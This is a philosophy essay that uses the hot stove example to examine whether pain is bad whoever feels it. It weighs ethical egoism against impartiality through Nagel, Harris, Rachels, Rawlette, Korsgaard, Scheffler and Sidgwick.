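# Can a self-regarding agent be moral? The hot stove argument, impartiality and egoism

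## The hot stove and what it is supposed to show

The hot stove argument in moral philosophy concerns the badness of pain. Almost all philosophers accept that everyone has a reason to keep their own hand off a hot stove, but they disagree about what follows. Some conclude that pain is bad whoever feels it, so a bystander who could prevent the burn has some reason to do so. Others conclude only that the burn is bad for the person who gets it, in which case a bystander who feels nothing may have no reason to act. The dispute matters for egoism, a family of views that put the agent's own interest first, because it bears on whether an agent that cares only about its own welfare could be moral.

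In *The Limits of Objectivity*, his Tanner Lectures at Oxford, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979) used the stove to challenge the view that pleasure and pain have no value that anyone could recognise from outside. If that were true, he argued, an onlooker who saw a person's hand coming down on a hot stove could not even say that the person had a reason to pull it back. He invited his audience to try withholding that judgement. If the example works, it establishes only that the person at the stove has a reason. Nagel also believed that pain is bad whoever feels it, but he argued for that separately.

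Sam Harris, an American writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, asked much more of the stove. In his book *The Moral Landscape* he argued that moral questions have right and wrong answers because they concern the well-being of conscious creatures, and he also compressed his case into eight tweets. The tweets are gone. Their text survives in The Wayward Axolotl's *Sam Harris's Argument For Objective Morality*, a hostile blog commentary whose author took it from a secondary source. In paraphrase, with the two gaps marked where they open, it runs:

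1. Assume that the universe contains no oughts, only facts about what is actual and possible.
2. Among the things that exist are conscious minds, which can have a vast range of experiences.
3. Many of those experiences "suck", and not merely by convention or personal bias. Anyone who doubts it can try a hot stove. *(Gap: from "this hurts me" to "this is bad for me".)*
4. Minds are natural phenomena, so a complete science would also tell us how to make life suck less.
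5. If there is anything at all that we should do, it is to avoid what really sucks. Anyone who finds this circular can go back to the stove.
6. People can misjudge experiences. Some things suck at first and turn out to be worth it.
7. People can also be selfish, and many solutions give one person a gain at another's loss. Better solutions do not, where "better" means that fewer things suck. *(Gap: from "bad for me" to "bad, whoever feels it".)*
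8. Morality is therefore a matter of understanding how the world works so as to avoid what sucks.

The move from pain to badness at step 3 is the easier one to defend. The blog's author once put a hand on a hot stove on purpose, to kill a wart on the thumb, and judged the result good. The author concludes that pain is a feeling, whereas value is a judgement. But step 6 already allows for this. People put up with bad things for the sake of good ones, and the burn can count against the treatment even if removing the wart counts for more. Nagel observes that people need no further reason to avoid pain but usually have one when they seek it, and here the reason was the wart. To reject step 3, a critic has to deny that pain counts against anything even for the person who feels it, as the blog's author does. An egoist has no need to deny this.

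Step 7 is harder to support, because step 5 has two meanings. It may mean that each of us should avoid what is bad for ourselves, or that all of us should reduce what is bad for anyone. The reader's own burn is decent evidence for the first meaning only, but step 7 needs the second, because it adds up everything that sucks, whoever has to feel it. Harris's account of "should" does remove the apparent clash between step 5 and a universe without oughts. In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris (2014) explains that to say we should take a path is just to say that it leads to happiness and not to misery. Even if we accept this account, it does not settle whose happiness counts. According to Ulmer's *They Are Both Right*, when Harris brought up a hot burner in a video with the philosophy broadcaster Alex O'Connor, O'Connor replied that nobody needs an "ought" to know that they don't want to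 touch it.

In *The Worst Possible Misery for Anyone*, the philosopher Mark Warren identifies a related mistake in Harris's argument, the move from "bad for someone" to "morally bad". He imagines an afterlife in which history's worst tyrants live in modest comfort, and a button that would give each of them one small misery, such as a cold for Pol Pot. The cold would be bad for Pol Pot, but it is not clear that it would make the world morally worse. Someone who hesitates to say that it would is thinking of justice, not of his own interest. So even a person who grants that pain is bad whoever feels it still has to say how that badness weighs against other things of value.

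### Two people and one stove

Suppose Jones is reading a letter and is about to lean his hand on a hot stove, while Smith sits across the kitchen. Jones clearly has a reason to move his hand, but does Smith have a reason to get up?

That depends on the kind of reason a burn provides. The general form of an agent-relative reason must mention the person who has it, as in "it would be in his own interest". The general form of an agent-neutral reason mentions no particular agent, as in "it would reduce suffering". If the only reason to prevent a burn is agent-relative, Jones has that reason and Smith does not. If there is also an agent-neutral reason, anyone within reach of the stove has it.

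The names come from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, and Nagel took them over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a test that Nagel had devised earlier: write the reason as a rule for every person, and look whether that person turns up again in the rule's condition. Buckland, in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, applies the test to the egoist and to the utilitarian, who holds that acts should produce the greatest total welfare. Let $R(x,\varphi)$ mean that person $x$ has a reason to promote $\varphi$. The two rules are then:

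$$\text{Egoist:}\quad \text{for all } x, \varphi:\ \ \varphi \text{ tends to benefit } x \;\Rightarrow\; R(x,\varphi)$$

$$\text{Utilitarian:}\quad \text{for all } x, \varphi:\ \ \varphi \text{ tends to maximise total welfare} \;\Rightarrow\; R(x,\varphi)$$

The egoist's rule has $x$ to the left of the arrow, and the utilitarian's does not. Both rules apply to everybody. The egoist claims that Jones has reason to look after Jones's hand and Smith has reason to look after Smith's, not that Jones's hand is special. An agent-relative reason need not be selfish. If Smith gets up because Jones is *his* brother, and would not have done so for a stranger, his reason refers to himself but is still a reason to help someone else.

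This is why it helps to distinguish universalisability from impartiality. Universalisability requires anyone who judges one case to judge every case with the same general features the same way. An egoist who says "each to his own hand" arguably meets this requirement. Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, so that swapping who gets what does not change the judgement. If Smith thinks a burn on his own hand is worse than an equally painful burn on Jones's, simply because the hand is his, he is not impartial.

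The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) distinguishes several forms of egoism. Psychological egoism is the claim that each person's only ultimate aim is their own welfare. If Smith gets up, he ultimately wants something for himself, perhaps gratitude or a quiet kitchen. Rational egoism is the claim that an act is rational if and only if it maximises the agent's own interest, and ethical egoism is the same claim about moral rightness. Psychological egoism is about how people behave, and evidence could refute it. Finding that people often sacrifice themselves would not refute the other two, since an egoist could call those people irrational or wrong.

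Three more terms are used in attempts to get from self-concern to concern for others. A veil of ignorance is a device in which people choose principles or policies without knowing which person they are. For example, Smith and Jones might have to agree on a rule about shouting warnings before learning which of them will be at the stove. Reductionism about persons is the view that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections, with no further fact. It raises the question of why Jones should care so much more about a burn to himself next year than about one to Smith today. Reward is the signal an agent learns from, as distinct from what the agent comes to value. If Jones thanks Smith for every warning, the thanks are the reward, but Smith may come to value either the thanks or the fact that Jones's hand is unharmed.

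### Three rankings of outcomes

A little notation makes it easier to see which examples bear on the dispute. Let $x_j$ stand for how well person $j$ fares in an outcome, and let $V_i$ be the value that agent $i$ puts on the outcome as a whole. Three simple value functions are:

$$V_i^{\text{self}} = x_i$$

$$V_i^{\text{impartial}} = \sum_j x_j$$

$$V_i^{\text{partial}} = x_i + \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} x_j, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

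The top formula is a self-indexed value function, which ranks outcomes only by how the agent itself fares in them. The sum in the middle passes the swap test, since exchanging Smith's and Jones's welfare doesn't change the total. Other formulas also pass the test, and any sum assumes that different people's welfare can be measured on the same scale. The partial function gives other people's welfare a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight the agent gives its own.

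Suppose a burn would lower Jones's welfare by 10 units, and getting out of the chair to prevent it would lower Smith's by 1. A self-indexed Smith compares 0 with −1 and stays in his chair. An impartial Smith compares a total of −10 with a total of −1 and gets up. A partial Smith, who gives Jones's welfare a weight of $\alpha$, compares $-10\alpha$ with −1 and gets up whenever $\alpha$ is greater than one tenth.

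If Smith's own hand is on the stove instead, all three functions imply that he should move it, so this case is not evidence for any one of them over the others. Several of Harris's other examples have the same problem. Harris (2011), in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, holds that nobody can coherently deny that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad. But "everyone" includes the egoist, so he too ranks that outcome last. Harris (2024), in *Facts & Values*, imagines a world of two people, Adam and Eve, who could take turns smashing each other in the face with a rock. Neither has to care about the other to see that this is a poor way to live.

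One of Harris's cases does separate the functions. He is buying his daughter a birthday present and could, at no extra cost, cure another little girl of cancer. He argues that if he shrugged and said "What is that to me?", we could judge his behaviour less good than it might be only by relying on an implicit notion of global well-being. A self-indexed agent would be exactly indifferent, while an impartial one would choose the cure. Most people will side with Harris. But because the cure is free, a partial agent with any positive $\alpha$, however small, would also choose it, so the case is evidence against giving others no weight but not evidence that they deserve equal weight. Harris recommends an "enlightened selfishness" in daily life, in which people care more about themselves and their children than about others, though he keeps the well-being of the whole group as the only global standard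 for judging outcomes.

The philosopher Russell Blackford had put the objection to Harris through an imagined woman, Alice, whom no fact or argument obliges to promote global well-being unless it connects with something she already values. Harris answered that a person can also say "What is that to me?" about logic and evidence, and nobody thinks worse of science for it. But Alice can accept logic, evidence and the badness of her own burns, and ask only why Jones's burns should matter to her. Harris's comparison doesn't answer that question, because it fits someone who rejects reasons altogether.

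### Whose desire it is, and what it is about

The phrase "an agent whose values refer only to itself" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the values are the agent's own or that they are only about the agent. In the notation, $V$ has the subscript $i$ in all three functions because each is some agent's own ranking, but only the self-indexed function has $x_i$ alone on the right-hand side. Every desire belongs to the agent who has it, but it need not be about that agent. Smith, for example, can want Jones's hand to be unhurt.

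Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, gets the credit for this distinction, which he used against psychological egoism. His best-known objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that people could get little welfare if welfare were all they wanted. Someone who enjoys hockey must want to play it for its own sake, because otherwise playing would bring no satisfaction. Likewise, someone who gains welfare from helping others must already want them to do well.

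A psychological egoist can accept the hockey example but resist the rest of the argument by suggesting that the helper may really want to be the one who helps, because he likes having power over people. Butler's distinction shows only that we cannot conclude that Smith acted for himself from the fact that he did what he wanted. It does not prove that anyone ever wants another's good for its own sake. The encyclopedia entry compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with a soldier who pushes someone else onto it. Both do what they most want to do. A theory that calls them equally selfish for that reason is only trivially true, and it ignores the difference that made selfishness worth discussing.

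Smith's own welfare may also depend on Jones's. If Jones's screams upset Smith, then $x_{\text{Smith}}$ falls when Jones burns his hand, and a self-indexed Smith may get up after all, though earplugs would protect his own welfare just as well.

### What "being moral" can mean

Being moral can mean acting as morality requires, accepting impartial judgements, or wanting other people's good for its own sake. A self-regarding agent may be moral in some of these senses but not others.

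Egoists have a respectable argument that they will mostly behave well. People need one another's cooperation, and others soon stop cooperating with anyone who visibly gives them no weight. So an egoist does best by acting as if others have weight. As the encyclopedia entry points out, this argument covers only those who can return a favor or retaliate, and a drowning stranger may be able to do neither. The argument also cannot justify a sacrifice like the first soldier's, since no later benefit could make up for the loss. Some egoists reply that the benefits of cooperation come only to those who really do give others weight. According to the entry, this is doubtful because other people often cannot see a person's motives and often do not care about them.

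Smith could accept the impartial judgement that Jones's burn would be every bit as bad as his own, and still do nothing to prevent it. Harris thinks such failures are common and are no evidence against the judgement. He knows how to lose ten pounds and wants to lose them, but he eats ice cream anyway. The parallel is imperfect because Harris at least wants to be thinner, whereas a strictly self-indexed Smith has no desire at all for Jones to avoid the burn. Many philosophers hold that a moral judgement must be capable of motivating the person who makes it, and they would doubt that this Smith had accepted the judgement at all.

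Wanting another's good for its own sake does not require impartial judgement. Smith may leap up to help his brother without considering whether a stranger's hand matters as much. By definition, an agent whose ultimate values are self-indexed does not want Jones's good for its own sake, however well it treats him. It may still be possible for such an agent to acquire that desire.

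## The case that pain is bad whoever feels it

People sometimes have a reason to want something they do not want. A self-indexed Smith has no desire for Jones to avoid the burn, but if pain is bad whoever feels it, Smith still has a reason to prevent it. Nagel made the best-known case for this view in the second of his Tanner Lectures and developed it in *The View from Nowhere* (1986).

His case covers only simple pains, such as the pain of a burn, which people undergo passively and want to be rid of without having decided to want it. It doesn't cover the pain of losing an election, because that pain depends on an ambition whose worth is open to question.

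### Three hypotheses about a burn

According to Nagel, a burn might not be bad at all, might be bad only for the person who has it, or might be bad, period. He used the hot stove to argue against the view that it is not bad at all. Jones's burn in itself gives Smith a reason to act only if it is bad, period.

Nagel thinks logic alone cannot settle whether the burn is bad, period, so he does not try to prove that it is. He thinks we can only compare hypotheses and ask which is most reasonable given everything else we are fairly confident of. David Hume imagined someone who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Nagel grants that this person may be consistent and have no false expectations, but thinks he is still unreasonable. Nagel thinks the egoist is unreasonable in the same way, so showing that egoism is consistent does not answer Nagel's objection.

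If headaches are bad only for the people who have them, then I have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but seen from outside, there is no reason for me to have one. Nagel finds it very peculiar that everybody should have reason to pursue a kind of result that has value only to the person pursuing it. An egoist might compare this to chess, where each player has a reason to win although it makes no difference to the world who does. But chess players choose to adopt the aim of winning and could drop it, whereas nobody chooses to adopt the aim of being rid of a headache. According to Nagel, the sufferer wants the pain to go away because it is bad, and does not make it bad by wanting it to go away.

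Nagel then imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why the pain of the patient in the next bed gives that patient a reason to take one. But he can't see how the other patient's pain could give *him* a reason to want that patient to have one. Nagel calls this question crazy. He answers that the other patient's pain is just as awful as the man's own.

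George Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that equal awfulness doesn't support this conclusion unless awfulness is itself agent-neutral, and that Nagel gives no reason to think it is. This is a good objection. Smith's mortgage may be as large as Jones's, but that gives Jones no reason to pay it off. Similarly, two burns could be equally awful, but each only for the person who has it.

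The best reply on Nagel's behalf is that a mortgage is one person's problem because he signed for it, and an egoist needs a similar explanation of why pain is only the sufferer's problem. The obvious candidate is that only the sufferer feels it. That explains why the sufferer knows about the pain first and is desperate to stop it, but it is much less clear that it explains why nobody else has a reason to stop it. Carlson is right that "bad for everyone" does not logically follow from "just as awful", but Nagel never said it did.

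### Who has to prove what

Nagel thinks the burn patient's question seems sensible to philosophers only because they have misplaced the burden of proof. They assume that a person has reason to care about his own interests, and they demand that any reason to care about someone else be derived from those. But once we can conceive of agent-neutral reasons, "bad, period" is a possible hypothesis about pain, and rejecting it also requires an argument. Nagel can think of only two arguments that would be enough. One would describe a cosmic order in which pain plays some essential part that makes it good or at least neutral, and nobody has managed that, since the problem of evil remains unsolved. The other would show that there can be no agent-neutral values, which takes more than pointing out that there is no proof they exist.

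For Nagel, pain being impersonally bad just means that anyone who can view the world objectively has a reason to want it to stop. He denies that this badness is a strange extra ingredient in the world, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought objective values would be. Nagel kept to this position in a much later book, *Mind and Cosmos*, where he says that we can come to see that another creature's suffering counts against an act by "generalizing from the evident disvalue of my own suffering".

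I think Nagel is right that egoism has no claim to be the default, but that doesn't establish his own view. His evidence for it is that anyone with a burn acutely wants to be rid of it and needs no training to want this. We would expect the same if burns were bad only for the people who have them, so the evidence doesn't favour either hypothesis. Nagel concedes that he is handicapped in arguing for his view because he finds it self-evident, but this doesn't help a person who doesn't find it self-evident.

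### Rachels's four tests

The philosopher Stuart Rachels (2002) looks for a stronger argument in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*. He calls ethical egoism "a wicked doctrine that is wickedly hard to refute" and examines four kinds of argument against it that he finds in Nagel's work. He concludes that three of them "fail utterly".

The simplest argument appeals to reasons that don't depend on whose pain it is. Nagel wrote in 1986 that the awfulness of his pain is a reason for him to be given morphine, independent of the fact that the pain is his. But Rachels points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Hedonic Value*, that an egoist thinks an awful experience just *is* one that is very bad for whoever has it. Saying that the awfulness has nothing to do with whose pain it is therefore assumes that the egoist is wrong. This is the same complaint as Carlson's.

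In the argument from dissociation, Nagel says he can detach his pain in thought from the fact that it is his, and it loses none of its dreadfulness. The argument from inability adds that even if he lost the concept of himself, and so could not think of the pain as his, he would still be aware of how bad it was. Rachels accepts both observations and denies that anything follows from them. The egoist can say that in such a state Nagel would not know whom the pain was dreadful for, though there would still be only one person with a reason to end it. This reply would fail for a pain that had no owner and was still dreadful, because its dreadfulness could not be relative to anyone. But Rachels doubts that such a pain is possible.

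He does think that introspection gives some grounds for rejecting egoism. His version of the argument runs as follows:

1. My most basic evidence that a pain of mine is bad is the experience of having it.
2. In that experience, what seems bad is the pain itself. The fact that it is mine is incidental to the judgement.
3. So my reason to end the pain rests on the judgement "this pain is bad", not on "my pain is bad".
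4. If someone else ended the pain, it would be "just as stopped" as if I had ended it.
5. So other people also have a reason to end it.

This argument does better than the others because it concerns a reason the egoist accepts. He agrees that he should pull his hand off the stove, and Rachels asks why. If the reason is how the burn feels, it doesn't seem to matter whose burn it is. An egoist who answers that the burn is his has added something he did not find in the experience. Rachels insists that he isn't assuming an impartial point of view, because all the evidence comes from the first person.

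Step 3 is the weak point. A judgement can be relative to something without mentioning it. A child who has never heard of time zones can look at the sun and judge that it is noon. Her judgement is true only where she is, though she gives no thought to her location. An egoist can say that "this is bad" is likewise relative to the person in pain, who doesn't have to think about whose pain it is because that is never in doubt.

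Rachels could reply that we have a reason to treat noon as relative, because people in other places look at the same sun and correctly judge that it is not noon. When Smith looks at Jones's burn, he doesn't feel the pain, but he doesn't observe that it isn't bad either. So we have no similar evidence that badness varies from one person to the next, though we also have none that it is constant. Introspection makes "bad, period" a natural reading of the experience, but an egoist can still resist it. Rachels ultimately claims only "some grounds" for that reading, which seems about right.

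### Can we observe that pain is bad?

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, who studied under Nagel at New York University, makes the bolder claim in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that we observe the badness of pain directly. She asks us to imagine a scientist listing all the qualities in human experience. After colours, sounds and smells, the scientist comes to two qualities that nobody can describe accurately except by calling one good and the other bad. Rawlette thinks these qualities give us our ideas of intrinsic goodness and badness. On her view, to be intrinsically bad, meaning bad in itself and not because of its effects, is just to have this felt quality of badness. She calls the theory "analytic hedonism". It is hedonism because it holds that only experiences are good or bad in themselves, and analytic because it holds that this is true by definition.

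The standard objection to such definitions comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. If "pleasant" simply meant "good", it would make no sense to ask whether something pleasant is good, and it clearly does make sense. Rawlette answers that "good" has several meanings. A pleasure can have bad effects, or be bad all things considered, so we can reasonably ask whether it is good in those senses. But she thinks we can't coherently say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. If someone earnestly said so, we would suspect he was talking about some other feeling.

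Even if Rawlette is right about the definition, Smith can agree that Jones's burn is intrinsically bad, since this only means that it feels bad, and still ask why he should do anything about what feels bad to Jones. Harris's definition of "should" ran into the same difficulty. Rawlette recognizes this difficulty and gives three reasons for thinking that the badness counts for everyone. First, when she is in pain, she feels that anyone who can help ought to, other things being equal. Second, the feeling contains no reference to any particular agent or action. A baby feels pain before it has any idea of acting for a goal. We learn only later which actions end pain, and other people's actions can end it as well as our own. Third, she thinks reductionism about persons leaves nothing about a single life that could make its pains matter only to its owner. Rawlette (2008) adds in her dissertation,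 *Normative qualia and a robust moral realism*, that aiming at anything less than the best balance of experience for all subjects arbitrarily ignores the claims of some experiences.

The example of the child who sees that it is noon is a problem for the argument that the experience of pain includes no reference to an agent, just as it was for Rachels. Introspective reports of how pain feels are more direct evidence, but they differ. Rawlette feels a claim on anyone who could help, while someone else may notice only a strong wish for the pain to stop, with no opinion about who ought to stop it. Andrew Hookom, in *But What Kind of Badness?*, rejects Nagel's argument because he thinks it depends on an implausible account of what pain is like. He prefers a view he finds in Kant, on which pain's badness is conditional on a desire.

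### Pain that people do not mind

Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, recognise a pinprick as painful but are not bothered by it. Rawlette describes similar effects from morphine and lobotomies. If pain can occur without being bad, the sensation itself is not what is bad about it.

Sharon Street concludes that the badness of pain depends on our evaluative attitudes. On her account, a pain is a sensation that the creature having it takes, without reflection, as a reason to do whatever would stop it. Christine Korsgaard holds a similar view and observes that lying down helps when we are in pain. We stop fighting the sensations when we lie down, though the sensations themselves stay the same.

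Rawlette thinks these patients lack a feeling and not just an attitude. Ordinary pain, in her view, has two parts, a bodily sensation and a felt badness, and morphine removes the felt badness. She argues that this felt badness can't simply be avoidance behaviour, because people sometimes pull away by reflex without consciously feeling pain. It also can't be a conscious plan to avoid the sensation, because newborn babies feel pain and make no plans. She also cites Paul Brand, who spent years developing artificial warning systems for people with leprosy, a disease that can destroy the sense of pain in the hands and feet. He made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that signalled when the wearers were harming themselves, but the patients carried on despite the signal. When Brand's team tried a system that caused real pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, the patients switched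 it off.

Rawlette infers that the brain needs a warning that is felt and motivating. But the leprosy cases don't settle her dispute with Street, because a neutral sensation combined with an irresistible urge to end it would have protected the patients' hands just as well.

Nagel's argument can survive either answer. If Jones had asymbolia, Smith would still have a reason to move Jones's hand, because of the damage, but Smith would have no suffering to relieve. The pain that matters is pain the sufferer minds. If Street is right that the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's attitude, it doesn't follow that pain is bad only relative to the sufferer, as an egoist might hope. Nagel notes that a value can depend on a desire in two ways. If someone wants a thing, his having it may be valuable *for him*. Or his having it if he wants it may be valuable, period. So even if Jones's burn is bad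 only because Jones minds it, everyone could still have a reason to see that people do not undergo what they mind.

Pains that people choose raise a different problem. The blogger who burned off a wart put up with the pain for the result, and would presumably have welcomed an anaesthetic. Other chosen pains are harder to explain this way. A marathon runner might be offered a pill that removes all the pain without changing her distance or time. If she takes it, the pain counted against the race all along. But if she refuses because the struggle is part of what she came for, it is hard to insist that her pain is bad and that bystanders have reason to stop it. Grief may be similar, since many mourners would refuse a pill that made them feel fine. Hookom uses grief to argue that what is true of pain as such need not be true of each particular pain.

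Nagel can set these cases aside because he limited his claim to pains unconnected to anything the person cares about, and the runner's and mourner's pains do have such a connection. "Pain is bad whoever feels it" then covers only burns, headaches and similar pains. This narrower claim is still enough for the dispute with the egoist, who denies that even Jones's burn gives Smith a reason.

### Reasons that people share

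So far, everyone on Nagel's side of the argument has located the reason in the pain. Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, thinks this is a mistake. She distinguishes two meanings of "a reason for everyone". On the view she calls Objective Realism, a value exists even if nobody can perceive it, and it gives reasons to everyone. On her own view, Intersubjectivism, values arise between people, who come to share one another's ends because of how they regard one another. Jones's burn is then bad for everyone *because* it is bad for Jones, and it does not also have to be bad in itself.

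To explain why Smith should share Jones's end, Korsgaard relies on a question Nagel used in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970): how would you like it if someone did that to you? A tormentor who takes the question seriously sees that he would resent such treatment as well as dislike it. To resent it is to think that the other person has a reason to stop, even if that person is a stranger to whom he is just someone. So he already treats a person's objection as a reason for others. Rachels points out that a determined egoist can reject this step by thinking that others should stop because it is *him*, not because he is a person. Korsgaard's argument therefore works on people who resent ill-treatment as persons, which is nearly everyone, but not on an agent that merely dislikes being hurt.

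Korsgaard's view has an advantage in explaining where such reasons come from, since it appeals only to people and their relations. She also draws the surprising conclusion that reasons do not add up across people. She holds that things are good or bad only because they are good or bad *for someone*, and that the sum of two people's happiness is not good for anyone. Suppose a nurse has one dose of painkiller, which can completely relieve either one patient whose pain is 10 or, if divided, two patients whose pain is 6 each. An impartial agent who adds up welfare compares 10 with 12 and divides the dose, although no patient has a pain of 12. Without adding, the nurse could still compare patients one at a time and treat the one whose pain is worst.

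That may seem attractive with these numbers, but it is less so if one patient is in one room and twenty are in another, all in equal pain. Most people would treat the twenty, even though none of them has a stronger claim than the one and there is no combined claim to appeal to.

Korsgaard uses a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams to illustrate the case against adding harms across people. Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, finds a captain about to shoot twenty innocent prisoners. If Jim shoots one of them himself, the captain will let the others go. To a utilitarian, Jim should obviously shoot, but few people could face the choice without feeling torn. If the deaths do not add up, Jim's refusal would at least be intelligible. She thinks the prisoners' own wishes matter a great deal. Jim's position is different if one of them steps forward and asks to be shot than if they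 all beg him not to kill, even though shooting would save the same number of lives in both cases.

Her view has more trouble with animals. She observes that Nagel's talk of suffering as bad in itself seems to cover animals that can't think about what they ought to do, even though he says elsewhere that reasons belong only to beings that can. On her own view, there would be no values in a world without rational agents, so nothing bad would be happening in a world inhabited only by burned animals. Anyone who finds that incredible has a reason to locate the badness in the pain itself after all.

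### How much impartiality follows

Even if Jones's burn gives everyone a reason, Nagel does not think Smith must count Jones's interests exactly as he counts his own. Someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a strong reason to practise, but other people have very little reason to care whether he does. *The View from Nowhere* makes the point with a man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro. Nagel's explanation, which he says is only rough, is that pain evokes an involuntary desire, whereas we adopt our ambitions. We can see that a headache is bad without sharing the sufferer's values, but to see the point of learning all the Beethoven sonatas by heart, we have to take up the pianist's perspective and not merely recognise that he has one.

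The climber still has some claims on strangers. His disappointment would be unpleasant, and that counts a little. Nagel also thinks everyone has reason to care about other people's general freedom to lead their lives. So Smith has a reason to relieve the climber's altitude headache and a reason not to have him locked up, but no reason to carry his bags. Korsgaard thinks this gives ambition too little weight. A climber explaining why she climbs will talk about the views, the struggle with the elements and the fears she overcame, all of which another person could come to appreciate. If someone nearby needs immediate help to carry out an ambition, Korsgaard says we have a reason to give it, out of respect for the person rather than for the mountain. Her view therefore requires more of us than Nagel's when someone has an ambition like climbing, though it requires less than adding up everyone's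 interests impartially when numbers are at stake.

Nagel is most demanding about pain. He holds that if you and a stranger are both injured, you have one dose of painkiller and his pain is much more severe, you should give it to him. An egoist would keep the dose. But the example does not establish strict impartiality, because a partial agent would also give up the dose if the difference in severity were large enough. If the stranger's pain is 10 and yours is 3, a partial agent hands it over as long as $\alpha$, the weight it gives to others, is above 0.3.

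Rachels looked for a good argument that people may give their own pain extra weight and found none. Some philosophers appeal to the separateness of persons, the fact that I have my pain and you have yours. Rachels replies that the sexes are separate too, and nobody thinks this makes it unreasonable for a man to make sacrifices that do not benefit men. He accepts that if one's own pain gets no extra weight, being as good as one could be would take vast sacrifices, but he says that it should hardly be easy. Rawlette also denies that anyone's interests count for more, though she allows people to concentrate their efforts for the practical reason that nobody can attend to all the misery in the world.

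The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler disagrees. As Korsgaard reports, he defends an "agent-centered prerogative", a right under certain conditions to neglect the overall good in favour of one's own commitments. A simple way to model it is to let people multiply their own losses by some number $M$. If avoiding a loss of $c_{\text{self}}$ to yourself would cost someone else $c_{\text{other}}$, you may avoid it when

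$$M \times c_{\text{self}} \;\geq\; c_{\text{other}}.$$

If $M = 5$, 2 hours of your own pain count as 10. You may avoid them if this leaves another person with 8 hours of equally bad pain, but not if it leaves him with 12. An impartial agent has $M = 1$ and would have to accept the 2 hours in both cases. As $M$ grows without limit, the prerogative approaches a permission to be an egoist, but at any finite value there is some amount of suffering in others that you may not ignore. The prerogative also differs from the partial value function in the previous section, which would rank your own 2 hours as worse than his 8. Scheffler's rule permits you to spare yourself, but you do nothing wrong if you accept the 2 hours instead.

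The formula does not distinguish between letting someone suffer and making him suffer. If Smith could escape 2 hours of pain only by holding Jones's hand on the stove, and the burn would hurt for 8 hours, the formula would permit this. Most people would want to add a rule against it. Scheffler is wary of such rules because he finds it paradoxical that a reason not to do something could fail to be an equal reason to prevent others from doing it. Nagel shares the puzzlement but takes the rules seriously. He describes a driver whose friends are badly injured after a crash on a lonely road. The driver could get a frightened old woman to hand over her car keys by twisting her grandchild's arm. A twisted arm is a much smaller evil than leaving the friends without a hospital, yet it is hard not to feel a serious dilemma. Nagel suggests that each of us has an agent-relative reason not to aim at another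 person's harm, besides the reason everyone has to want less of it.

Korsgaard objects that this leaves out the child. If a man has an agent-relative reason to climb Kilimanjaro but stays at home, strangers may think him irrational, but they have no grounds for complaint, because it is none of their business. If Smith's reason not to burn Jones belonged to Smith in the same way, Jones would have no grounds for complaint either. But Jones plainly does, so Korsgaard concludes that the reason must belong to both of them.

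## The egoist's case: value is always value for someone

An egoist who says only that his burn is bad *for him* has conceded nothing about anyone else's burn. Calling it simply bad would concede most of what Nagel wanted. Henry Sidgwick, though a utilitarian, took this careful egoist seriously in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). The egoist he described takes his own greatest happiness as the ultimate end of his actions and thinks it reasonable for everyone else to pursue theirs.

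### An egoist who is careful with the word "good"

Sidgwick thought he could derive impartial benevolence from two principles that seemed to him as certain as anything in ethics. Paytas (2015), in *Bound to Aim at Good Generally*, reconstructs the derivation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. From "the point of view of the universe", no individual's good is more important than the equal good of another.
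2. A rational being should aim at good generally, and not merely at some part of it.
3. So each of us should give another person's good as much regard as our own, unless it is smaller, or we are less sure of knowing what it is or of bringing it about.

"The point of view of the universe" is a figure of speech for considering everyone's good while ignoring which of these people one is. Under the exception in step 3, Smith could spend most of his day looking after himself without being partial, because he usually knows more about his own hand than about Jones's and can protect it more reliably.

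The derivation works against Jones, an egoist, if he says that everyone should be pleased his hand is unhurt because his happiness is a good thing. Sidgwick can answer that Jones's happiness cannot be a more important part of the good than Smith's equal happiness. But Jones can avoid this reply, and Shaver (2022), in *The Decline of Egoism*, finds two ways to do so in Sidgwick's text. Jones can avoid the word "good" and say only that he ought to aim at his own happiness, or he can call his happiness good but decline to take the point of view of the universe.

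C. D. Broad, a later Cambridge philosopher, described an egoist who concedes even more. This egoist agrees that equally pleasant experiences are equally good, no matter who has them, but denies that he should aim at good generally. He thinks each person is properly concerned only with the goods that are states of his own mind. Hastings Rashdall asked why it should matter whose pleasure it is, if pleasure is the end. As Shaver points out, many opponents of egoism are in no position to press this question. They think a person should keep a promise even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, and the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought a man's relation to his father could justify doing less good for his father instead of more good for someone else. Anyone who agrees with them already accepts that what we ought to do depends on how we are related to a good as well as on how large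 it is. Broad's egoist simply thinks that only one relation matters. (G. E. Moore, who in *Hedonism* called Sidgwick's tolerance of egoism absurd, charged the egoist with contradicting himself.)

### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick found egoism plausible, so he did not call the egoist consistent but unreasonable, as Nagel later would. He wrote that common sense treats the distinction between one individual and another as real and fundamental, and that each of us is concerned with the quality of our own life in a way we are not concerned with anyone else's. He could not see how to prove that this distinction should not decide a person's ultimate aim.

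Shaver calls the passage obscure, and it is a weak argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most natural reading is that Sidgwick was noting facts that utilitarians also accept, such as that each of us has a separate history and separate memories. But he was not really offering a proof. He thought rational egoism contains a self-evident axiom of prudence, just as utilitarianism rests on an axiom of benevolence, and self-evident axioms don't need to be derived.

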